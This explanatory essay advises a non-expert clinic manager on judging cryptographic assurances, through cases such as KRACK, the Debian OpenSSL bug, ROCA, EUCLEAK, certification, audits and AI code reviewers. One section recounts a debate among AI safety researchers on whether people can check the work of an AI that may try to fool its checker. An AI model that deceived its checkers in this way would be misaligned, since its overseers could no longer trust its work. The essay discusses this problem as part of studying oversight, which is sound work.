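With WPA2's most common encryption method, an attacker could read and replay packets. With either an older method or a newer one, the attacker could also forge them. The fault was worse on some Linux and Android devices, where reinstalling the key replaced it with zeros. Vanhoef estimated that half of all Android phones were affected. Windows and Apple's iOS were not vulnerable to the main attack because they violated the standard by ignoring a repeated message 3. Traffic that also used TLS had a second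 layer of encryption, so the clinic should run TLS between its sites even if the network is already encrypted.

### What the proof left out

The KRACK attack on WPA2 Wi-Fi did not contradict the security proofs for the handshake or the encryption. Changhua He and colleagues had proved that the handshake keeps the session key secret and that each side confirms the other's identity, and both remain true during the attack. The encryption proof assumed that packet numbers never repeat under one key, but nobody had proved that the handshake guaranteed this.

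Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, found three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which was enough to hide KRACK:

- It did not model the properties of the encryption.
- It included only one of the counters, the one for broadcast keys, and took for granted that this counter never goes back.
- It treated the handshake as a straight line from the first message to the last, without the loops that let a device reset a counter.

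A buyer could hardly have noticed the problem, because the abstract of the 2005 paper states that the proof holds "for a variety of failure recovery strategies", which sounds as if it covers lost messages. Testing would not have helped the clinic manager either, because the connection keeps working during the attack. According to Vanhoef, jamming message 4 looks just like ordinary radio interference.

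Vanhoef noticed the problem while looking at a program he had already read many times, when he wondered what would happen if it called the key-installation function twice.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way Handshake Attacks and Analysis of Security Properties* examines whether attacks like KRACK break a property that the standard requires or show that the list of required properties is too short. For the properties proved in 2005, the list was too short because it did not include a rule against installing the same key twice.

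### Fixing the fix

IEEE, which maintains the Wi-Fi standard, changed it so that a device does not reset its counter when it receives the key it is already using. Vanhoef and Piessens (2018), in *Release the Kraken*, got around this for group keys, which access points use for broadcasts to every device on a network. They held back a message containing the group key then in use, waited until the device had switched to newer keys, and then delivered it. Because the old key differed from the current one, the device installed it again with its old counter. An attacker could then replay broadcasts but could not read private traffic.

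Vanhoef and Piessens also examined manufacturers' patches. Apple's update for macOS stopped the original attack, but a Mac still reused its random number when it renewed a session key. Some common access point software also reused its own random number. A Mac connected to such an access point would have got the same key at every renewal. Of 18 devices they tested, half accepted any replayed broadcast.

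Vanhoef and Piessens proposed a stronger fix but did not analyze it formally. In 2020 Cremers and colleagues modeled WPA2 in Tamarin, this time including counters, repeated messages and the power-saving mode that the 2018 attack had used. In their model, an attacker learns a key whenever a device reuses a packet number with that key. The unpatched protocol was vulnerable to KRACK in this model. After adding two countermeasures suggested by Vanhoef and Piessens, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake provides injective agreement.

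This first security argument for the patched protocol came 17 years after engineers introduced the handshake. It did not settle whether an attacker could make a device reinstall a group key, and it did not cover side channels or mistakes in particular products.

WPA3, the successor to WPA2, uses a different handshake. In *What a Mesh*, Metere, Lilli and colleagues (2026) built one model of the messages and another of the states each device goes through. The 2005 proof had largely left out those states. They studied a version of the standard that already included fixes for earlier attacks on WPA3, and found more than 20 further problems, including deadlocks, in which a device gets stuck and stops responding. Not all of the problems lead to practical attacks. The latest revision of the standard includes most of the changes they proposed.

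### Whose fault it was

In slides for a talk also called *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef (2017) drew two lessons about proofs. Researchers had proved both parts of WPA2 secure separately, but not together, and a model that is proved secure can differ from the code that runs. A widely used Linux program remained vulnerable even after its developers had changed how it handled repeated messages. Vanhoef therefore wanted formal verification of the programs themselves.

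The cryptographer Matthew Green mostly blamed IEEE. In *Falling through the KRACKs*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, he complains that IEEE writes its standards in private meetings and gives researchers free access only six months after publication. By then manufacturers have often built the design into their products. The original standard also described the handshake in scattered pieces of pseudocode, with no complete account of a device's states. Green thinks such protocols are about as complex as people can check by hand, and that software should check them instead.

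Cremers and colleagues make it hard to believe one reader's claim that joining the two proofs would have been easy if the standards body had insisted on it. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and its mechanisms interact so subtly that the researchers saw little hope of analyzing them one at a time.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, defends the proofs and points out that He et al. limited theirs on purpose, as everyone must. The harm comes when researchers announce that they "have proved this protocol secure", because others then stop looking for flaws. A clear description of a proof should direct the next reviewer to the parts the proof does not cover.

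Galois has a commercial interest in its argument because it sells this kind of work, but the argument fits this case. A list of what the 2005 proof left out would have included repeated messages and packet counters. Nobody followed up on those omissions in time. The clinic manager can ask for such a list with any proof, and a specialist should start with it.

### Debian's missing randomness

A security proof also assumes that keys are random, but one of the most popular versions of Linux generated non-random keys for 20 months.

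In September 2006, Debian's developers changed their copy of OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to create keys, to stop warnings from a tool that looks for memory errors. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) explain in *When Private Keys are Public* that the change also stopped the library from mixing unpredictable data into its random number generator. The library mixed in only the length of that data.

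The process ID, a number that the computer gives to each running program, was almost the only thing that still varied. On Debian at the time, it went up to 32,768. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) puts the total at 294,912 possible keys of each size (about 2¹⁸), nine times the number of process IDs, because the keys also depended on the type of machine. An attacker could generate all of them within days and then look up the private key for any affected server.

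The algorithms were sound, and anyone who checked a key's length would have found the advertised 2,048 bits.

Weimer (2008), in *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, announced the flaw on 13 May 2008 and credited Luciano Bello with the discovery. Installing the corrected software did not fix keys that already existed. Debian's advice, quoted in LWN's *Cryptographic weakness on Debian systems* (2008), was to recreate them all from scratch. Many people never did:

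- Yilek and colleagues scanned more than 50,000 web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months after the announcement, 30 percent of the servers that were vulnerable at the start still were. Companies that certify web servers had also continued to approve weak keys.
- In 2013, according to Heninger, 31,111 computers still used weak keys for remote logins.
- In 2024, Hackaday's *This Week in Security* (2024) reported at least 855 weak keys still in use for signing email, about a quarter of a percent of the domains checked. Böck (2024), in *The Debian OpenSSL bug and other Public Private Keys*, names Cisco, Oracle, Skype and GitHub among those affected.

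A former administrator at a marketing company in Nevada saw the flaw months before Bello but didn't understand it. He writes in *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) that in 2007 he noticed that more than half of the company's new virtual servers had the same login key. He had set them all up with the same script, so the key generator had started with the same process ID each time. When he tried to reproduce the problem, his extra commands changed the ID, and the matches stopped. He replaced the duplicate keys and did not investigate further.

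A layperson could also have seen this, since comparing keys takes no cryptographic training, but only with enough machines. Two keys made with randomly chosen process IDs match about once in 32,768 times, so a match becomes likely only with more than 200 such keys. The clinic has two sites, so it probably has too few keys to find a match.

*16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) describes badkeys, a free tool and website that checks a public key for known flaws, including Debian's. The clinic manager could use it in a few minutes. It can't detect a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, such as one in a new AI-written program that makes keys from the date.

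### What a certificate covers

A supplier may offer the clinic an official certificate instead of a proof, such as one issued under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which describes what the product protects, against whom and under what conditions. A laboratory examines the design, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. A government body, such as Germany's BSI, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

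The certificate usually gives a level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level shows how thoroughly the laboratory examined the claims in the security target, so a product with few claims can still have a high level.

FIPS 140 is a US and Canadian scheme for cryptographic modules, the parts of products that carry out cryptography. Laboratories run known-answer tests, confirm that the module uses approved algorithms and examine how it handles keys. At the higher levels, they also test its resistance to physical tampering.

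Under both schemes, the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. This gives the laboratory a reason to keep the manufacturer happy, although the authorities accredit laboratories and review their reports.

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration. When the manufacturer fixes a flaw, the new version may need another review, which can take months. A customer who must use certified products may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate. Certificates also expire, and NIST scheduled those issued under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the standard, to end in September 2026. The manager needs no training to look up a certificate's status, version and scope in the official online lists.

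### Certified products that failed

In 2010 the German security firm SySS examined encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim. The drives used AES with 256-bit keys, and several had FIPS 140-2 certificates. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive a code to unlock it. This code was the same whatever the password was, so SySS wrote a program that sent it without asking for a password.

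NIST replied that the flaw appeared to be in the program that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified. That was probably correct, but it was no help to someone who had lost a drive full of patient records. The manager could not have found the flaw by trying wrong passwords, because the program rejected them, but a careful reader of the certificate could have asked whether it covered the password check.

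ROCA (2017) was a flaw in how chips from the German manufacturer Infineon made RSA keys. An RSA public key contains a number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software chose only primes of the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a fixed product of small primes, "mod M" means the remainder after division by M, and only k and a vary. Researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that this left so few possibilities that an attacker could recover the primes from N. They estimated the cost at no more than about $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

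The flaw had existed since at least 2012 in chips with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2 certificates. It affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people used to sign documents and vote online. The researchers thought that at least tens of millions of other keys might be weak.

Once they published the pattern, anyone could look for it in a public key. Because M is a multiple of 11, dividing an affected N by 11 always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10. Sound keys leave each remainder from 1 to 10 about equally often, so only about one in five leaves 1 or 10 by chance. Repeating the test with other small primes soon separates weak keys from sound ones. Badkeys also checks for ROCA.

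In TPM-FAIL (2019), Daniel Moghimi, Heninger and two colleagues studied the component that stores keys in many computers. They found that in Intel's version and one from STMicroelectronics, the time taken to make a signature varied slightly with a secret number. They used these differences to recover a signing key from Intel's version in 4 to 20 minutes and, in another test, a server's key over a fast network in five hours. Intel had offered its version in processors since 2013. The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria certificate at level EAL4+, under requirements that explicitly covered timing attacks.

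EUCLEAK (2024) was a side channel in another part of Infineon's software. Thomas Roche of the French firm NinjaLab measured the electromagnetic signals from a YubiKey, a small device that people use to log in, and recovered its secret key. An attacker must have the device for a while, open it and use equipment worth about €11,000. According to Roche, the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

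If each evaluation had had an independent 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been about 1 in 4,600. More likely, the evaluators used similar methods on the same software and missed the flaw for the same reason. Certificates for products that share a component are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

In July 2025 the Polish firm Security Explorations extracted a private key from an eSIM, a built-in replacement for a phone's SIM card. The eSIM ran Kigen's software on a certified chip. The software did not check apps properly, so it could run malicious ones. Security Explorations had warned in 2019 about similar flaws in the underlying technology. Kigen sent out a patch over mobile networks.

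In October a group at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company announced TEE.fail, an attack on some Intel and AMD server processors that encrypt memory to keep even the server's owner from reading a customer's data. The researchers built a device for under $1,000 that recorded traffic between the processor and the memory. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, which is the fault that loses the guessing game for encryption. The researchers used this fault to extract the keys that the processors use to attest to their own security. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their attacker models, but such attacks may matter a great deal to a customer whose data sits in someone else's building.

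### The cases by cause

Some of these failures have more than one cause. KRACK, for example, also involved an incomplete model.

| Main cause | Case | Time before publication | Could a layperson have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | TEE.fail | Several years | No, but the manufacturers had stated the exclusion |
| Unsafe combination | KRACK | 14 years | No |
| Bad randomness | Debian | 20 months | Yes, by comparing keys from many machines |
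| Bad randomness | ROCA | At least 5 years | Not until researchers published the pattern |
| Side channel | TPM-FAIL | Up to 6 years | No |
| Side channel | EUCLEAK | 14 years | No |
| Checks that missed the faulty part | USB drives | Not known | No, but the certificate's scope was a clue |
| Checks that missed the faulty part | Kigen's eSIM | About 6 years after a similar warning | No |

The earlier failures had other causes. OCB2's proof contained an error, Dual EC allowed a deliberate trapdoor, and some verified programs had faults in their specifications or outside the verified code.

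Only Debian's flaw was visible to a layperson before experts announced it, and the one person known to have seen it did not recognize it. In most of the other cases, a requester could do nothing until researchers published the problem, and then had to act quickly.

### The flaws that never reached customers

A list of failures makes proof and certification look worse than they are, because people write papers about certified chips that break, but few people hear about the flaws that laboratories find before a product goes on sale. According to figures NIST published from the early years of its program, laboratories found security flaws in 80 of the first 164 modules they tested and in 88 of 332 implementations of individual algorithms. Manufacturers had to correct these flaws before they could get a certificate.

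NIST has issued about 5,000 certificates for cryptographic modules. Nobody can calculate the true failure rate, because most certified products are never examined as closely as Roche examined the YubiKey. A handful of famous failures out of 5,000 therefore doesn't establish that certification has a very good record.

The failures also differ in how much they help an attacker. EUCLEAK requires physical access, skill and expensive equipment, whereas anyone with SySS's program could open one of the USB drives. The proof of the Wi-Fi handshake still had value because it ruled out attacks that steal the session key or impersonate the access point, and KRACK did neither.

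The clinic should therefore prefer a certified product to a similar uncertified one. The clinic's AI-written program has not been through either scheme, and a certificate for a library inside it would not cover the rest of the program.

### Planning for replacement

The outcome of each disclosure depended largely on choices the designers had made years earlier. Estonia's cards could also use elliptic-curve keys, which ROCA did not affect, so when the government suspended the weak certificates in November 2017, cardholders could switch to those keys online or at a service point. YubiKey's maker, Yubico, had replaced Infineon's software in new devices before Roche published EUCLEAK, but the software in older YubiKeys cannot be updated, so worried owners had to buy new ones.

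Manufacturers could fix KRACK, an attack on WPA2, and updated devices would still work with older ones. But Vanhoef expected many phones and other devices never to receive the update. An access point could protect most of them by not resending message 3 of the handshake, though this would reduce reliability somewhat.

Cryptographic agility is the ability to change algorithms without rebuilding a system. But if a system supports both an old method and a new one, an attacker may be able to trick the two sides into using the old one. The clinic should therefore have the old method switched off as soon as both sites have moved to the new one.

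Replacement also has to start early enough. The mathematician Michele Mosca described the problem with three numbers. Suppose notes must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and an attacker will be able to break it in z years. There is a problem if

x + y > z

because the clinic will send its last note under the old method in y years, and that note must stay secret for another x. If notes must stay secret for 30 years and the replacement takes two, the old method has to last 32 years. Nobody knows z, but the clinic can make y smaller by choosing products with algorithms that are easy to change.

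Monitoring mainly helps with other kinds of failure. The clinic's logs may show logins from an unknown computer or a key that changed without a reason, but not an eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic and reads it later.

The clinic also needs to find out when somebody discovers a flaw. This requires a list of the products, libraries and chips it uses, with their versions, and a person who checks the list against published security warnings. Many owners of cards and laptops affected by ROCA did not know that their devices contained an Infineon chip. After a warning, the person who checks the list has to find out whether an update is enough or whether the clinic must also replace its keys, as Debian's users had to.

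Nobody will publish warnings about a cipher that only the clinic uses, or add a test for it to a tool like badkeys, so the clinic would have to find and fix the cipher's flaws alone.

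## Relying on reviewers, human and AI

Every check described so far leaves something for a specialist to judge, such as whether an axiom is true or whether a model of the attacker is realistic. The clinic manager therefore eventually has to rely on a reviewer, but is no more able to judge the reviewer than to judge the cipher.

### Choosing an expert without being one

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers don't. Buyers offer an average price, owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the lemons remain. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, applied this to security products in 2001. Vendors say their products are secure, but buyers can't tell whether they are, so they won't pay extra for protection.

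The same thing can happen with reviews. Suppose a careful review of the clinic's program costs the reviewer $40,000 and a hasty one costs $10,000. Both end in a well-written report. A manager who can't tell them apart might offer $25,000. A careful reviewer would lose $15,000 at that price, while a hasty one would make $15,000.

Akerlof pointed out that guarantees, brand names and licences can keep markets working when buyers can't judge quality. Reputation protects buyers less in security, because a clinic whose reviewer missed a flaw may never find out. Ian Grigg, who writes on financial cryptography, argued in 2008 that comparing security to used cars understates the problem, since sellers of security often don't know whether their product works either. Certification helps somewhat, although the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory.

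In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, what other experts think, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. The manager can't follow the arguments. Agreement among other experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they all relied on the same source, as many did with OCB2's faulty proof.

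Goldman thought track records were the most promising way to judge experts, because a layperson can sometimes check that an expert was right, for example by watching for a predicted eclipse. The closest equivalent in cryptography is a published attack that someone else has run, so Schneier's question about what a designer has broken is also a good one to ask a reviewer. The record has to be in the right field, though. Someone who breaks ciphers may know little about Tamarin models, and a person skilled at either may still miss a message counter returning to zero.

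### What an audit covers

An audit contract sets which version the reviewer examines, which parts are in scope, and how much time is available. An AI can write a 20,000-line program in an afternoon, but one person needs 100 hours to read it once at 200 lines an hour, a common guideline for careful reading. If the contract pays for 40 hours, the reviewer has to choose what to skip.

A reviewer can also miss a flaw in code they did examine. In 2013 Matthew Green and Kenneth White raised money from the public to audit TrueCrypt, a popular free program for encrypting disks. The firm iSEC Partners did the first part of the audit, which covered the program's Windows driver, and found eleven problems, none of them a backdoor. In 2015 James Forshaw of Google found two more flaws in that driver. They let an ordinary program take full control of the computer. Forshaw said that Windows drivers are complicated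 and such flaws are easy to miss.

The number of flaws in a report is hard to interpret. Twelve may mean a good reviewer or a bad program, and none may mean the reverse. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting known errors in a program to measure how well people find them. If a reviewer finds *p* of *P* planted flaws, along with *r* real ones, then

estimated real flaws = r × P / p

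If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted flaws and 4 real ones, the estimated total of real flaws is 5, so one probably remains to be found. The method assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. But subtle design flaws are much harder to plant than missing checks in code, so planted flaws tend to be easier to find, and the estimate will usually be too low.

Before paying, the manager can ask for the report to include the reviewer's name, the exact version reviewed, what was left out and the hours spent. The report should also state whether the reviewer checked the repairs, since a repair is new code.

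### Twenty-one cryptographers and a galactic attack

Most people can't commission a review of the standards they depend on. In November 2026, a panel of cryptographers reviewed an AI's results on such standards on their behalf.

On 16 November Anthropic gave several cryptographers a collection of results about lattices, the grids of points behind HAWK and two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude had found the results. Four papers appeared on 30 November. One describes a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice-based systems.

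The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) published its verdict the same day, two weeks after its members first saw the material. Its website lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They include Green and Heninger, who has studied weak keys in practice. Another member, Vadim Lyubashevsky, helped design both standards, so he knows them deeply but also has a reason to want them to survive, a combination that is common in a small field.

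CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs "vastly more computation" against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The panel calls the attack's scale "galactic", and even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of these schemes.

The attack is still important because of how its cost grows. The standards use structured lattices, which are built from repeating components of size *n*. Cryptographers had believed that the cost of a quantum attack rises exponentially with *n*, roughly like 2ⁿ with some constant in the exponent. The new attack is quasi-polynomial, which for a fixed number of components means a cost of about

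n^(c × log n)

for some constant *c*. If *c* were 1, with logarithms to base 2, then doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the cost only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. An exponential cost of 2ⁿ would go from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². So for large enough *n* the new attack wins easily.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA, however, keep *n* at 256. 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations equals 256¹²⁵, so the real exponent is above 125, not the 8 of the simple example. The standards reach higher security levels by adding components, which also increases the new attack's exponent.

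The panel expects somebody to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older public-key methods with far less work. It also advises using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. The clinic's supplier can do both, and the manager can ask whether it has.

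### What the panel relied on

Two weeks is fast, given that Nasr and Carlini needed nearly a month to trust a single attack on shortened AES. But the panel had an easier question to answer about ML-KEM. The paper doesn't threaten the standard even if its attack works, because the attack would require far too many resources to be practical.

The reassuring results depend more on other people's work. All four papers come with proofs that Lean has checked, but Martin reports that as of 1 December only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers. The panel also used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost.

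One of CIRG's most reassuring sentences is a second-hand report that Anthropic "said it found no improvement" in attacks by ordinary computers, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. The panel considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices, but it also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, what resisted and how much effort they spent. In Martin's article, the panel itself "found no quantum improvement" against the simpler lattices, so a single retelling turned the company's report into the reviewers' finding.

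Other specialists described the same attack in ways a layperson would struggle to reconcile. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote on the morning of the release that some of the main forms of post-quantum cryptography are "not really 'post-quantum' at all". Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported that the research weakens the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly". Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, wrote the next day that the research does not break lattice-based cryptography.

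Otto and Ryan don't really contradict Aaronson. Aaronson is a theorist of quantum computing, and for him a problem stops being hard once the computation needed to solve it grows slowly enough with the problem's size. He added that the attack seemed impractical. Otto and Ryan were writing for people who run systems. A manager who saw only Aaronson's sentence might have made the mistake of switching off the clinic's post-quantum protection.

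The announcement was messy. Rumors circulated for two weeks, including false claims that the result broke RSA. One person who had been briefed posted a fingerprint of the main paper's title so he could later prove he had known it. According to Aaronson, somebody used two AI models to guess likely titles until one matched the fingerprint. The panel's website went up before its statement was ready, with a list of eminent names and the promise of something to come. Knodel (2026) observes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that people took the existence of a group meant to calm such situations as evidence of a catastrophe.

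### When the reviewers can't talk

On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organizations to speed up their move to those standards.

By then the public was worried about the separate, secret discoveries that affect cryptography already in use, which US agencies had announced the day before. Anthropic and OpenAI later confirmed that those discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST seems to have expressed confidence only in the published work, and that it didn't name any algorithm in its statement.

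Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy. That leaves everyone else with hints. As he recounts them:

- Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and says it was briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve methods are affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance singled out and inferred an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
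- Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken, and warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people.
- Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

None of this is a review that outsiders can examine. The manager doesn't have to resolve this, though, because people with and without access to the evidence give nearly the same advice, to move to post-quantum methods. They disagree about how quickly to do it. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take important systems down, so the clinic should ask its supplier for a tested update and a date for it.

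### Is checking easier than making?

Hiring a reviewer makes sense only if judging a design is easier than producing one. AI safety researchers have argued at length about whether it is, because many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on people checking work they could not have done themselves.

In 2022 John Wentworth gave an example in which checking a solution is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but Turing proved that no method can always determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Wentworth argued that people usually believe checking is easier because they look at problems whose solutions happen to be easy to check.

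Paul Christiano replied that a customer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one that is 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Someone who can't tell whether a program will stop can also send it back. The clinic manager does the same by refusing a new cipher and asking for AES.

Wentworth thought this missed the main difficulty, which is that someone may be trying to fool the checker. He said it's easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide one flaw in one place and the defender has to look everywhere. But he said that confirming a specific flaw is usually easy once somebody points to it, so a second AI can search for flaws and a person can check what it reports. He asked for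 examples of a vulnerability that is real but very hard to confirm.

Another participant answered that the customer can never know from this that no flaws remain. The AI finds a problem, someone fixes it, and the AI looks again. Schneier's client went through the same cycle with the four versions of his cipher.

Later cases support Christiano on practical attacks. For example, anyone can check the attack on HAWK-256 by running the program that forges a signature. But the seven-round AES attack, which took Nasr and Carlini so long to confirm, partly answers his request for a counterexample. When a weakness would take too much computation to demonstrate, checking it can be almost as hard as finding it was.

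A related exchange that year used AES as an example. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had argued that evaluating proposals is easier than generating them. Wei Dai, who wrote a well-known cryptographic library, objected that people too readily believe informal arguments with hidden flaws, and pointed to the history of cryptography as an example. Christiano replied that there is "basically no question" that recognizing a good cryptosystem is easier than creating one.

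Dai used AES as an example. Cryptographers spent decades discovering the kinds of attack that a cipher must resist. Dai roughly guessed that designing AES with that knowledge took perhaps a tenth of the effort. Cryptographers still can't prove that AES is secure. Dai suggested that if they could reliably recognize a secure cipher, finding one would be trivial by comparison.

The two men were counting different kinds of work. For a cryptographer with today's knowledge, testing a cipher against the known attacks may well be easier than inventing a good one. Dai also counted the work of gaining that knowledge, and pointed out that it is incomplete. If the clinic uses AES, it benefits from work that other people have already done. It could pay someone to test a new cipher against the known attacks, but it couldn't buy the equivalent of the twenty-five years people have spent looking for new attacks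 on AES.

### Seven bugs in CIRCL

Christiano's arrangement, in which an AI searches and a person confirms, already works on real code. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven bugs that zkSecurity's AI reviewers found in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of experimental and post-quantum cryptography. Cloudflare has fixed all seven and paid rewards for most of them. zkSecurity is Chaliasos and Pham's company and sells an AI auditing tool called zkao, so it had a reason to publicize the success, but the fixes are public.

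The first bug is in a program that splits an RSA key among several people so that a group of them must cooperate to sign. The program has to calculate powers of each person's number exactly, but it used a format that stores whole numbers exactly only up to 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. For person number 20, the 16th power is about 70,000 times larger than that, so the program rounded it and produced wrong shares of the key.

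| Bug | AI's rating | Cloudflare's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding when splitting an RSA key | Critical | Low |
| A proof in which the prover could choose the security setting | High | Low |
| Combined signatures accepted without checking that the messages differ | Medium | High |
| A proof that ignored a minus sign | High | Low |
| A skipped check on a key shared in advance | Medium | Medium (already reported) |
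| Numbers too large for their format when combining key shares | High | Medium |
| Broken access rules in a scheme that encrypts for groups of people | Critical | Critical |

The AI and Cloudflare agreed on two of the seven ratings. By Cloudflare's standards, the AI rated four bugs too high and one too low. A manager who worked through the AI's list from the top would have left the second most serious bug until near the end.

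Experts were involved both before and after the models searched for bugs. Zksecurity's researchers tried the models with a simple prompt and with instructions maintained by its specialists. The company credits six of the seven bugs to models with those instructions, the last to zkao, and none to the simple prompt, which is what the clinic manager would probably use. Afterward, people checked every candidate, worked out whether an attacker could exploit it and reported it. Chaliasos and Pham write that candidate findings are easy to produce but trustworthy reports are not. A0, the auditor of written proofs, also needed experts for this checking.

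An AI reviewer can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, in which experts marked the errors. It tests separately whether a model recognizes that a solution is flawed and whether it finds the flaw the expert found. Some of the programming examples are arguments that a solution is wrong, where the conclusion is correct but the supposed error is harmless. If the clinic's program has a serious fault and the AI flags a different line, the manager may repair that line and think the problem is solved.

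Getting a review at all may become harder. Anthropic and OpenAI said in their December statement they are strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

### What a second model adds

If one AI approves the design, the manager can ask another to review it. Suppose each model misses 20 percent of flaws. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4 percent. But if the second model misses 60 percent of the flaws that the first one missed, 12 percent get past both.

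Models tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking at random among three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and larger, more accurate models made highly similar errors even when different companies had built them.

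Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. In the same study, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. This is a problem for a requester who has one leading model write a design and another grade it.

CryptanalysisBench allows a rough calculation for cryptography itself. The five models missed 7, 12, 12, 13 and 17 of the 49 breakable schemes. If their misses were independent, the number of schemes missed by all five would be, on average,

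49 × (7/49) × (12/49) × (12/49) × (13/49) × (17/49) ≈ 0.04

The models all missed three. This is partly because some schemes are hard for anyone to break, and it needn't mean that the models work alike. The effect on the clinic is the same either way, since a design that defeats one model is more likely to defeat the next.

Shared blind spots also make a standard estimate of the remaining flaws too low. In 1992, researchers at Bell Labs took a method that biologists use to count fish and applied it to software. Suppose one reviewer finds 8 flaws, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. The two have found 10 different flaws, so about 2 remain. If the software has another 8 flaws that neither reviewer can see, the estimate is still 12.

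A second model is worth using because it is cheap to run, and any flaw it finds matters as much as one found by the first. Its approval should count for less than the first model's, because the two may miss the same flaws. A person with different training, or a tool that works differently, such as a test against an independent program, is more likely to catch what both models missed.

### People who work with an AI's help

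The remaining possibility is that a manager advised by an AI becomes a good enough judge. Early evidence was discouraging. In a study first released in 2022, Neil Perry, Megha Srivastava, Deepak Kumar and Dan Boneh gave 47 people security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an AI assistant based on OpenAI's Codex. On most tasks, those with the assistant wrote less secure code, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. When asked to encrypt a text, they more often used trivial ciphers and left out the check for tampering. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts did better.

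That assistant is long obsolete, and even then not every study found the same result. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a small program in C, and those with an AI assistant produced serious security bugs at most 10 percent more often than those without.

Experience does not reliably stop developers from accepting insecure code. In 2024 Sanghak Oh and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three tasks and secretly tampered with the AI assistants that some of them used. Developers with a tampered chatbot were more likely to accept insecure code than those with a tampered autocomplete tool or no tool. In *Insecure by design*, a briefing paper from January 2026, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues describe developers who were confident in interviews that they would catch an AI's mistakes but did not catch them as well as they expected. They also write that novices tend to treat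 working code as good enough.

These people were writing code, but the manager only has to judge it. In experiments closer to the manager's position, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and researchers score the outcome against experts' answers. Ajeya Cotra called this "sandwiching", because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. As Recchia and colleagues recount, Samuel Bowman and others tried it in 2022 with exam questions and questions about long texts. People who could talk to a model did better than the model alone or people without it.

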